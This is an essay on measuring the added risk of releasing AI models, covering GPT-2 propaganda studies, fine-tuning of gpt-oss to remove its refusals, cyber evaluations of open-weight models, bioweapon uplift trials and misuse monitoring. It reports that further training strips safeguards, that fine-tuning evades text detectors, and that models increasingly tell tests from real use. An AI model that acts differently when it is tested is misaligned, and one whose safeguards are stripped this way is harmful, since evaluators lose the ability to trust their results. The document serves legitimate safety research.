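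People may find a story credible without being persuaded by it. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, found that reading the generated text did little to change people's views on foreign policy. Kreps paid for the research herself, but it was not fully independent of OpenAI, which employed Brundage and gave Kreps and McCain early access under a non-disclosure agreement.

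### The work behind a hand-picked story

The two experiments use the same models but represent different actors. Picking stories by hand represents the work of an actor whom the appendix describes as malicious, with reasonable language skills and time to spend. The automated pipeline is closer to a spammer who posts whatever the model writes.

If reading a draft takes m minutes and a share p of the drafts is good enough, each usable story takes roughly m/p minutes of labour. A reader who spends two minutes on each draft and keeps three out of 25 would need about 17 minutes per story, so a propaganda office with ten English speakers could produce nearly 300 a day. This method would not work for a lone spammer who wants 10,000 comments, or for someone whose English is too poor to recognise bad drafts.

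A better model raises p, so part of what it adds is saved labour, which a comparison of only the best stories misses. The two larger versions of GPT-2 tied at 75%, but one may have needed far more discarded drafts than the other. The two Cornell experiments also can't show how much picking the best stories helped, because they used different questions and scored the answers differently.

Credibility tests also don't measure how hard a model's text is to detect, which matters to defenders. OpenAI trained a simple program to tell GPT-2's text from human writing, a task on which guessing would be right half the time. It was right 88% of the time for the smallest version and only 74% for the largest, so the full model's text was harder to detect. A stronger detector that OpenAI published with the full model reached about 95%, which the company still considered too low to rely on alone.

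### Fine-tuning, and how to compare two models

Comparing the versions as published leaves out how users can modify them. Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie of the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and generated about 50 texts from each of their four models. They counted the most distinctive words and used software to sort the texts by topic. Each model had quickly picked up the vocabulary of its ideology, and the texts fell into fairly clear groups. The output sometimes argued against the model's ideology, apparently because a source had set out an opponent's case to rebut it.

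These tests showed that the text resembled its sources but not that it would persuade anyone, which the researchers planned to study by surveying experts and lay readers. They also found, in a small sample, that fine-tuning made the text much harder for Grover's built-in detector to recognise. Because the detector almost never flagged human writing, they thought that even one or two flagged texts in a hundred from a particular network of accounts would be reason to suspect it.

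The Middlebury researchers compared fine-tuned models with ordinary GPT-2. They did not compare GPT-2's different sizes with each other or with a human propagandist, so OpenAI could not use their results to work out how much one more release would add. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that nobody knew how to compare the potential for misuse of models with different strengths, especially after fine-tuning. Grover, for example, wrote believable news more reliably than GPT-2, but GPT-2's more general training might make it easier to misuse in other ways. Some models are also easier than others to adapt to a new language or subject.

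They suggested considering the time and expertise that someone needs to produce a given amount of text of a certain quality, with the model and without it. Suppose the task is to write 100 product reviews that pass as genuine. A fluent writer who takes five minutes over each needs 500 minutes. If checking and correcting the model's drafts takes one minute each, the model saves 400 minutes. Someone who barely knows the language could not do the task at all without the model, so the model gives that person a new ability.

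Measuring the minutes a model saves puts different models on the same scale, even though Grover might save more time on news and GPT-2 more on reviews. The measure also accounts for the actor using the model. Solaiman and colleagues warned that the figures would change as tools improved. Collecting them requires timing people at work, as researchers do in trials with recruited participants.

### Marginal risk

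The comparison with and without a model later became central to the argument over open-weight models, under the name "marginal risk". In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues use the term for the risk that a release adds beyond what existing technology allows. They also set out a six-step procedure for assessing it, which appears in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness.

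The analyst first specifies a threat, such as a spammer who fills a shopping site with fake reviews. The analyst then establishes what risk exists without open models, and what defences exist. People already hire writers to post fake reviews, for example, and sites already look for groups of accounts that share an internet address. Next, the analyst gathers evidence of how much risk publishing the weights would add, works out how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

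Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also argued that people who disagreed about open models had often studied different steps under different assumptions. The GPT-2 studies differ in the same way. The Cornell experiments provide some evidence of what a larger model adds, but do not include a comparison with the price of a hired writer. The Middlebury study examines one possible defence and barely covers what propagandists could already do.

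Assessing marginal risk prevents pointless restrictions, but the baseline rises with each release, which brings back the slow drip problem of small increases adding up. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous when it scores 50 on some test, and that today's best open model scores 10. Ten releases that each add five points would raise the score to 60, although no developer added more than five.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open-weight release against the one before. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that risk can build up gradually this way without being noticed, and adds that organisations have no shared baseline. Companies have a reason to choose a baseline that suits them. Google DeepMind's safety framework allows the company to justify a deployment by how little risk it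 adds relative to competitors' models, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lowered the company's mark for this.

The objection is sound, but the comparison is still useful. Marginal risk is the right measure of what one developer changes by publishing. Total risk matters for deciding when everyone should stop and how much to spend on defences. A baseline with a fixed date, such as Anthropic's, makes it possible to track how much the total has grown since then.

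### OpenAI's worst case for gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested what the larger model could do if someone trained it further to misuse it. The published version scored zero on one set of long-form biology questions because it declined to answer them. After further training, it beat the approximate expert score of 20%. Testing only the published version would therefore have missed the model's ability to answer these questions.

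The researchers assumed an attacker in the Goldilocks zone. This actor has machine learning skills, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

Wallace and colleagues compared their modified gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged that o3 fell short of the level at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on all the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average.

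The comparison with open rivals was closer. The modified model generally outperformed DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, and it scored about three to five points above DeepSeek R1 in the SecureBio tests. But when the researchers tested the published version and its rivals without a web browser, on most tests another open model scored at or near the published version's level.

Extra training hardly helped with hacking. The model scored below o3 on every test, and none of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints. The researchers estimated that the model could solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles if it had 367 tries at each. A well-resourced group searching for flaws in its own copy of a program might be able to make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on someone else's network could not.

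Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish it. They gave their own model extra training but tested rival models as published, so they underestimated the rivals and overstated how much gpt-oss added. Correcting this error would strengthen their conclusion. However, their training sets were small and their software tools basic, so a more inventive attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss. They also warned that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level without any obvious jump, and advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

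### Government tests in 2025 and 2026

Wallace and colleagues worked for the company that wanted to release the model. Outside testers have since examined many open-weight models, mostly from Chinese developers. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. It was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on the earlier DeepSeek V3.1.

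The gains in hacking ability were larger in 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this model, released in June, was probably the most capable open-weight model yet, with hacking abilities like those of a closed model from February. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 a month later, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The test included a simulated attack on a company's network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and Kimi K3 reached step 17. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

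On a test of turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's own assessment had given GLM-5.2 21.4% on the same test, so a difference of two or three points between models is weak evidence that one is better at this task, but an eight-point gap is more convincing.

The best closed American models were still well ahead, reaching step 28.5 on average in the network attack. In the browser test they took full control of the target in about 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did. But the testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, which the public versions keep, so these scores do not show what a criminal could already do. Comparing an open model with the full ability of a closed one therefore understates what the open model adds for people who cannot get around those safeguards.

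An open model can also expand what people can do by being cheaper, even if it is no more capable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the costs of two models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. A hundred such tasks would cost $1,250 with Claude and $28 with DeepSeek. That saving is trivial for a state, but it might matter a good deal to a student or a small-time criminal.

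Conclusions about Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, depend heavily on who tests it. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that it completed three of 13 simulated attacks in tests by Irregular, an AI security company, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 came much closer to the leading models, producing working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's own Mythos.

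Anthropic restricts access to Mythos because it fears misuse. A security company that already has Mythos gains almost no hacking ability from GLM-5.3. A criminal without that access may gain much more, because the best model otherwise available to him may be much weaker. A single figure for the marginal risk of GLM-5.3 averages over people in these different positions.

### Whose ability the tests measure

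The testers were experts with plenty of computing power. OpenAI used its most effective internal training techniques on gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues noted that assembling some of their data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. Their results are therefore an upper bound for weaker actors but not for the strongest. AISI's results are not an upper bound for the strongest actors either, because it had not tuned the open models. CAISI used only prompts to test GLM-5.2's safeguards and called the results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

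The upper bound is probably loosest where the user has to do a lot of the work. Getting gpt-oss to its worst case took a team of specialists. In the simulated network attack, the model did nearly everything itself once it had a foothold, so a weaker user might come closer to the testers' result. But the network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had put in a route for the attacker to find.

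A result can also change after the release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that users may weaken a model's protections by fine-tuning it, and that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A comparison on release day covers only the model as it was then, under the conditions the testers chose.

AISI sorts its hacking tasks by the human experience they usually require. Of 70 tasks, 18 suit people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as data analysts, and eight need more than ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2's four-month lag was the same at every level. The levels show only whose work the model can do, and what a data analyst could achieve with it also depends on whether the analyst can set it up, give it a sensible target and notice when it has failed.

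## Trials with people: what participants achieve with the information

The Cornell researchers recruited hundreds of people to read GPT-2's stories, but they did not ask anyone to write propaganda with it. A trial of users measures more directly what they can do. Researchers choose people of known skill, give some of them a publication or a model, set everyone the same task and compare the results. The difference between the groups is usually called "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the term most often means a change in human ability or performance that results from access to AI.

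Researchers give the item to one group and withhold it from a control group of similar skill. The first group's success rate minus the control group's estimates the gain in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework for people of that skill. Researchers usually assign people to the groups at random, so that the more talented or determined do not all end up in one group.

The size of the difference is called the effect size. If information raises success from 20% to 40%, the effect is 20 percentage points, or a doubling. A small trial can easily miss an effect of that size. With ten people in each group, the typical result would be two successes against four. If the information were useless, luck would still produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. With 100 people in each group, the typical result would be 20 against 40, and luck would produce a gap at least that large about twice in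 a thousand trials.

Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if luck alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. They also report a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of effects that fit the data. A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. When power is low, "no significant difference" may mean that the information did not help, or only that too few people took part to detect an effect.

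### The Nth Country Experiment

The best-known trial of what people can do with published information was about nuclear weapons, not AI, and had no control group. When France became the fourth country to test a nuclear weapon in 1960, American analysts began to worry about an "Nth country", any of the unknown number that might follow. The laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, decided to find out how far such a country could get with public sources. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory wanted to know about "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons".

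According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes declassified documents, the experiment began in spring 1964 with two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory expected the experiment to take one year, but it took about three years of part-time work.

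The physicists could read only unclassified publications, but they could have calculations run on the laboratory's computers. Their supervising committee communicated with them only in writing, because the physicists might have guessed from a member's facial expression that they were on the right track.

Dobson and Selden finished their design in December 1966, and the laboratory judged it in a "hypothetical test" the following April. They learned the result only after their final briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, an experienced weapons designer, told them that the device would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. The experiment's conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon.

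One successful team shows that a task is possible, but not how often other teams would succeed. When an official asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested that they could not, because the laboratory selected its recruits strictly and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The result therefore applies to very able people without weapons experience, and is little evidence of what an average graduate could do.

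No one built the device. The experiment's report estimated that a reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million, require several hundred staff and cost around $10 million a year to run. Selden said decades later that a terrorist group could develop a weapon "if they're really technically savvy and have a lot of resources".

The three years may overstate how long a design would take. The physicists chose the harder of two approaches partly because it was more interesting, and acknowledged that they could have finished the other much sooner. Two reviewers at the time pointed out that a government might care more about quick results.

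The National Security Archive (2003) reported that the Department of Energy had released the experiment's summary report with heavy deletions. The department also withheld the list of publications the physicists had used, although every item on it was unclassified. Withholding the list makes sense, because an attacker has to work out, among other things, which public papers to read.

### Skill that nobody has written down

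The main argument against reading too much into Livermore's result concerns tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice or from each other rather than from documents. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who define it as knowledge that nobody has made explicit, and perhaps nobody can. For example, a researcher who can tell by looking that a cell sample is unhealthy may not be able to explain how.

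MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used the history of nuclear weapons and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to developing them. They wrote that if all design stopped and the last designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense have been "uninvented". A later generation would still have the documents but would partly have to reinvent the weapons.

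An article in The Independent cited the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. Its physicists expected the hard part to be producing the nuclear material, not turning it into a bomb. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought the work would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks the physicists had underestimated.

The argument may be stronger for biological weapons, because living organisms react to small differences in handling. *Barriers to Bioweapons*, by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, draws on archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. It argues that developing these weapons is slow and expensive, and that programmes have rarely achieved their goals, however much they spent.

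Ouagrham-Gormley's article *Barriers to Bioweapons*, in the journal International Security, attributes many of the difficulties of developing bioweapons to management and the social environment. These affected small programmes, such as those of South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, as well as large ones. Secrecy adds to these problems by stopping people from sharing what they have learned. An attacker who must hide is therefore worse placed to acquire tacit knowledge than a student with the same ability. George Mason University (2024), introducing an interview with her, reports her view that AI does not remove the barrier, since new tools require new expertise.

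A defender of the Livermore experiment can reply that the physicists produced a credible design without mentors in weapons design and without being able to pick up hints from their supervisors' expressions. A credible paper design was therefore possible without experienced designers' tacit knowledge. The physicists had an advantage over the scientists of the 1940s, because they knew that a bomb could work and could read two decades of published research.

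This reply holds for design but not for construction, which the experiment never tested. The physicists had also spent years learning how to do physics, and much of what they learned was presumably tacit. Frank told officials that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that transferring knowledge and understanding was much more difficult.

Tacit knowledge can also become easier to transfer. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology has partly eroded it in the life sciences, with implications for biological weapons. A video can show a movement that a written protocol describes badly. Sceptics such as Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, answer that delicate laboratory work depends on muscle and sense memory, which people learn from hands-on mentors. An AI model that answers a beginner's questions might partly replace a mentor, and researchers have begun to test this in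 real laboratories.

### The first trials with chatbots

The earliest trials of AI tested written plans. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) summarise them in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A 2023 classroom exercise found that chatbots could give non-scientists relevant information about dangerous biology, but it had no control group.

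In a controlled trial published in January 2024, RAND assigned 15 small teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from summer 2023. Experts rated how viable the plans were, and the ratings of the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time). In a trial from the same period, OpenAI gave GPT-4 to some of the 100 participants, half of them biology experts and half students. Access to the model improved their results mildly at most, and the improvement was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made.

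When a trial measures many things, some results can look significant by chance. If a model has no effect and researchers make ten independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the ten must be significant at the 0.5% level. This reduces false alarms but makes a real effect easier to miss, and in a safety test with few participants that drawback outweighs the benefit.

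By contrast, in a small trial by Anthropic in 2025, participants who used Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as the control group on planning tasks, and those who used Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high. Each group had eight to ten people. By then the question was whether people could turn a better plan into laboratory work.

### From written plans to a real laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine, harmless three-day procedure. Five had the internet, and the other five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. One person in the internet-only group and three in the AI group completed the procedure on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were three and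 four.

The trial was too small to be conclusive. Three of the five people in the control group succeeded, so even a perfect score for the AI group would not have been statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about 22% of the time. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably raised the scores of both groups. In an earlier version of the pilot, a model that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button.

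Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such trials should mainly describe how people use AI, because people vary too much for formal tests. Their notes on the red button support this. But a company deciding whether to release a model needs some estimate of how much it raises the chance of success, and a description doesn't provide one.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. After giving everyone four hours of training in using chatbots, they randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 could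 use the internet with AI tools blocked.

Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks. The five tasks together model how scientists produce a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the researchers chose harmless materials that participants could not combine into anything dangerous. They told participants the goal of each task but not how to achieve it. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, so they could not choose a more favourable one afterwards.

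That measure was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter, multiplying it by about 2.6, or anything in between.

The interval is wide because almost all participants failed. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. In a separate survey, specialists and people with good forecasting records predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The slightly more than twofold increase the researchers had planned for still lies inside their interval. The trial is therefore good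 evidence against a very large effect on beginners, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

Other measures slightly favoured the AI group, which did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the other group (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%. That difference was statistically significant, though Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks.

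The researchers also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, more of the AI group than of the comparison group reached the step. After seeing the results, they combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62). This analysis would carry more weight if they had planned it in advance, because researchers who know the results can unintentionally choose a method that favors the conclusion they want.

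### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Hong and colleagues' result seemed to support the argument from tacit knowledge. Both groups called YouTube their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that laboratory skills are easier to learn from demonstrations than from text. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users came to see the models as less useful. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

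Researchers from SecureBio and RAND then read the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. In the one task where the AI group did worse than the control group, participants first had to choose the right components, a step done entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to complete the task, so most failures seemed to have happened during the laboratory work.

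*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that many of the 56 people ordered several components, only a few of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right components and a suitable method in their last attempt. Twelve people succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29 who could have succeeded.

The models had often given incorrect advice, so lack of laboratory skill was not the only obstacle. If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and done as well at the bench as those who made the right choices, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who made the right choices may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even so, it implies that more than half would have failed despite good advice, which is consistent with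 a real barrier of tacit knowledge.

The difference matters for later models because developers can correct bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes and handled badly written questions better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift.

### Large gains on a screen

A computer-based trial gave a very different result with models from the same period. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight tests, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who could program, worked either with AI or without it throughout.

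Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Experts using the internet but not AI had also taken four of the tests, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may make the novices look better than they were. Some participants had helped test language models before, so they may have been better at questioning them than most beginners.

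The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran a larger trial on written attack plans. Their 527 participants had some relevant education, such as a college course, but had not completed a degree in the field. One group planned with internet search alone, another with an unreleased AI model, and a third without the model on the first day and with it on the second. This design let the researchers measure separately how the model affected making a plan and improving one. In at least one field, the two effects went in opposite directions.

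Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI. The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale. AI materially improved only the radiological plans, and it helped least with biological ones. Amazon added safeguards before release, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the limits.

Experts thought the model's instruction matched that of a specialist teacher in 19% of rated plans in biology and 69% in chemistry, but plans did not improve materially in either field. A model can therefore teach well without improving a plan much, perhaps because novices can already find enough on the internet to write one.

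The grades are uncertain. For the biological plans written with AI, scientific experts put the average chance that a weapon would reach its target at 7%, while experts on terrorism and security put it at 25% for the same plans. Nobody could check which estimate was more accurate.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, shows how a trial can measure the marginal risk of a single release. Reflection gave ten novices its own model, Beam, and another ten Moonshot's Kimi K3, and asked each to write a plan, which experts marked against 14 indicators. The difference between the groups was not significant. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift, but the trial cannot support that claim because nobody worked without AI. At most, it suggests that Beam adds little for someone who already has Kimi K3, and even that is uncertain because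 there were only 20 participants, one of whom had an extreme score.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Written plan | Internet with and without AI | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 | Written answers | Internet with and without AI | At most mild uplift, not significant |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | Laboratory work | Internet with and without AI | 4 of 5 against 3 of 5 |
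| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory work | Internet with and without AI | 5.2% against 6.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Problems on a computer | Internet with and without AI | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Written plan | Internet search or AI | Material uplift in one field of four |
| Reflection | 20 | Written plan | Two AI models | No significant difference |

### Why results on paper and in the laboratory differ

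Participants in both trials used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better models cannot explain the gap between the fourfold gain on computer tasks and the lack of one in the laboratory. The tasks differ in several ways that favour a gain on the computer tasks.

On a written test, the user can copy the question into the model and submit its answer, and the score then mostly measures the model. In a laboratory, the novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it well enough to get useful advice, judge whether the advice is sensible and carry it out. Experts also write the test questions using the right terms, while a beginner may not know what to ask.

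Each added stage in a procedure also lowers the chance of finishing it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a job has three stages and a novice has a 0.4 chance of completing each. The chance of completing all three is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. If AI raises the chance at each stage to 0.5, the total nearly doubles to 12.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, a trial would need about 280 people in each group, almost four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. A trial that counts only finished products can therefore miss help that would be clear in a test of a single stage.

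Researchers can reduce this problem by scoring each stage separately. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend letting participants attempt every stage, even if they have failed an earlier one, and choosing a task that almost nobody can finish without AI, so that any improvement is easy to see. The two recommendations work best together, because researchers learn little from a hard task when hardly anybody in either group finishes it, as the trial by Hong and colleagues showed.

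The same comparison is a reason for caution about written plans. A grader may forgive a missing detail that would ruin the real work. Gupta and colleagues told their graders to overlook some of these omissions because participants had only hours to write. Experts may also mark a plan down for an error that a real attacker would find and correct after the first failure.

### Hacking, where the screen is the workplace

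The gap between written answers and practical results should be smaller for computer attacks, because a working program is itself the practical result. An AI agent can also run the program, read the error message and try again, which leaves the user less to do by hand.

Much of the research uses capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems to find hidden pieces of text. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed 41 people who used AI in a live contest at a university, while AI agents attempted the same new puzzles on their own. This comparison can show whether people improve on what the agents achieve alone. Measuring uplift would require comparing the participants with similar contestants who had no AI.

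*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) studied one person with no experience of testing systems for weaknesses who learned to solve security puzzles with an AI agent. It found signs that the agent gave the learner a structure to follow and sped up progress. A case study like this can show how the agent helps, but it cannot separate the agent's contribution from the learner's own talent.

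Results from controlled trials in this field can also become outdated quickly. The people who failed RAND's hacking puzzles with 2025 chatbots might have solved them with the agent that Sperisen and colleagues tested in 2026, without learning anything new about hacking.

### Volunteers and attackers

Some differences between volunteers and attackers raise the success rates in a trial, and others lower them. Hong and colleagues gave their volunteers an equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, which a real attacker would have to acquire in secret. Each volunteer also worked on separate tasks and never had to combine them into a single project. Success rates in such a trial may therefore overstate what an isolated attacker could achieve.

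On the other hand, the volunteers worked for about two months and could not study the subject outside their sessions, whereas the Livermore physicists needed three years. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the chance of eventual success is about 84%. If the chance of giving up is 50%, the chance of success falls to under 10%. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody catches the attacker, but it shows how much a trial with a fixed number of sessions can understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

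Researchers also have to decide whom to test. Most have chosen novices, partly because company safety frameworks refer to them. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with no relevant education, who they thought could not act on the instructions, and people with more training, who they thought could already plan an attack. The group they chose resembles the Goldilocks zone, but they assumed where that zone lies instead of measuring it. A biologist from a neighbouring field could gain more than either a novice or a specialist. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that such experts may use AI to bridge gaps in their knowledge, and that uplift may depend on how much the user already knows.

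The control group can become outdated as well. Hong and colleagues had to block AI summaries in search engines to create a group without AI. Their comparison measures the combined effect of all the models of mid-2025, but a laboratory considering one more release needs to know what that release would add for people who already have chatbots. Reflection's comparison with Kimi K3 addresses that question, though it is open to the slow drip problem.

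Trials are also slow. RAND tested models from summer 2023 and published in January 2024. Hong and colleagues finished in August 2025 and published the following February, and by November 2026 newer models had stopped making some of the errors that held their participants back. Romero-Severson and colleagues estimate that designing, approving and running a laboratory trial can take months, which is too long to repeat for each new model. They propose running a few large trials to find exactly where AI helps people, then building automated tests of those points that developers can run on every later model.

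## Monitoring: who has been seen misusing released models

In monitoring, investigators look for people who are misusing a model or planning to, then work out from their behaviour how skilled they are and what the model did for them. Investigators can observe motive and ability together, unlike in a trial, where researchers choose how skilled the participants are and no participant wants to do harm. But they can only do this for people who leave some trace.

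### OpenAI's forum watch in 2019

While it held back the larger versions of GPT-2, OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns, and talked to security experts. Solaiman and colleagues explain that less skilled actors often coordinate abuse in public. OpenAI therefore treated public discussion as an early sign of private work, and looked for evidence that anyone had moved on to writing code or instructions.

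OpenAI's monitoring found no large-scale misuse of GPT-2 and no clear sharing of malicious code. Some people discussed using the model for spam and phishing, where senders need huge volume because few messages succeed, and a small number announced plans for misuse. The people in these discussions showed little understanding of machine learning, and follow-up checks found no sign that they had the resources or skill to carry out an attack. Discussion had declined by the time OpenAI released the medium version in May. OpenAI attributed the early interest to press coverage of the February announcement. If so, the publicity was an attention hazard that mostly reached people who could not use what OpenAI had published.

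Finding no sign of misuse by states or criminal syndicates is much weaker evidence than finding none by forum regulars, because such groups do not plan on public forums. For example, suppose there is a 30% chance that a group is building a tool with GPT-2. If the group consists of forum regulars and monitoring has an 80% chance of noticing the work, finding nothing lowers the estimate to about 8%. If the group is an intelligence service and the chance of noticing is 5%, finding nothing lowers the estimate only to about 29%. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out work by states or sophisticated criminals, and knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

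OpenAI still counted the result in favour of release, because it expected the decision to matter mainly for the two lower tiers of actor, which are also the easiest to observe. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the threat from these tiers was less immediate than they had thought. They added that a spammer would still have found it difficult to get convincing template messages out of a model consistently without a person checking them.

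This reasoning misses some actors in the middle. A fraud ring with money but no machine learning staff probably could not have rebuilt GPT-2, so withholding the weights would have made a difference to it, and it had no reason to post its plans on a forum. Before November, monitoring forums could detect misuse only of the smaller versions and the copies that other people had published, which is indirect evidence about the full model.

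### A forecast for propaganda

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive attempt to sway the opinions of a target audience. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues from Georgetown University, Stanford University and OpenAI tried to predict how language models would change such operations. They had consulted 30 specialists at a workshop in October 2021, including Connor Leahy, who had made his own copy of GPT-2 in 2019.

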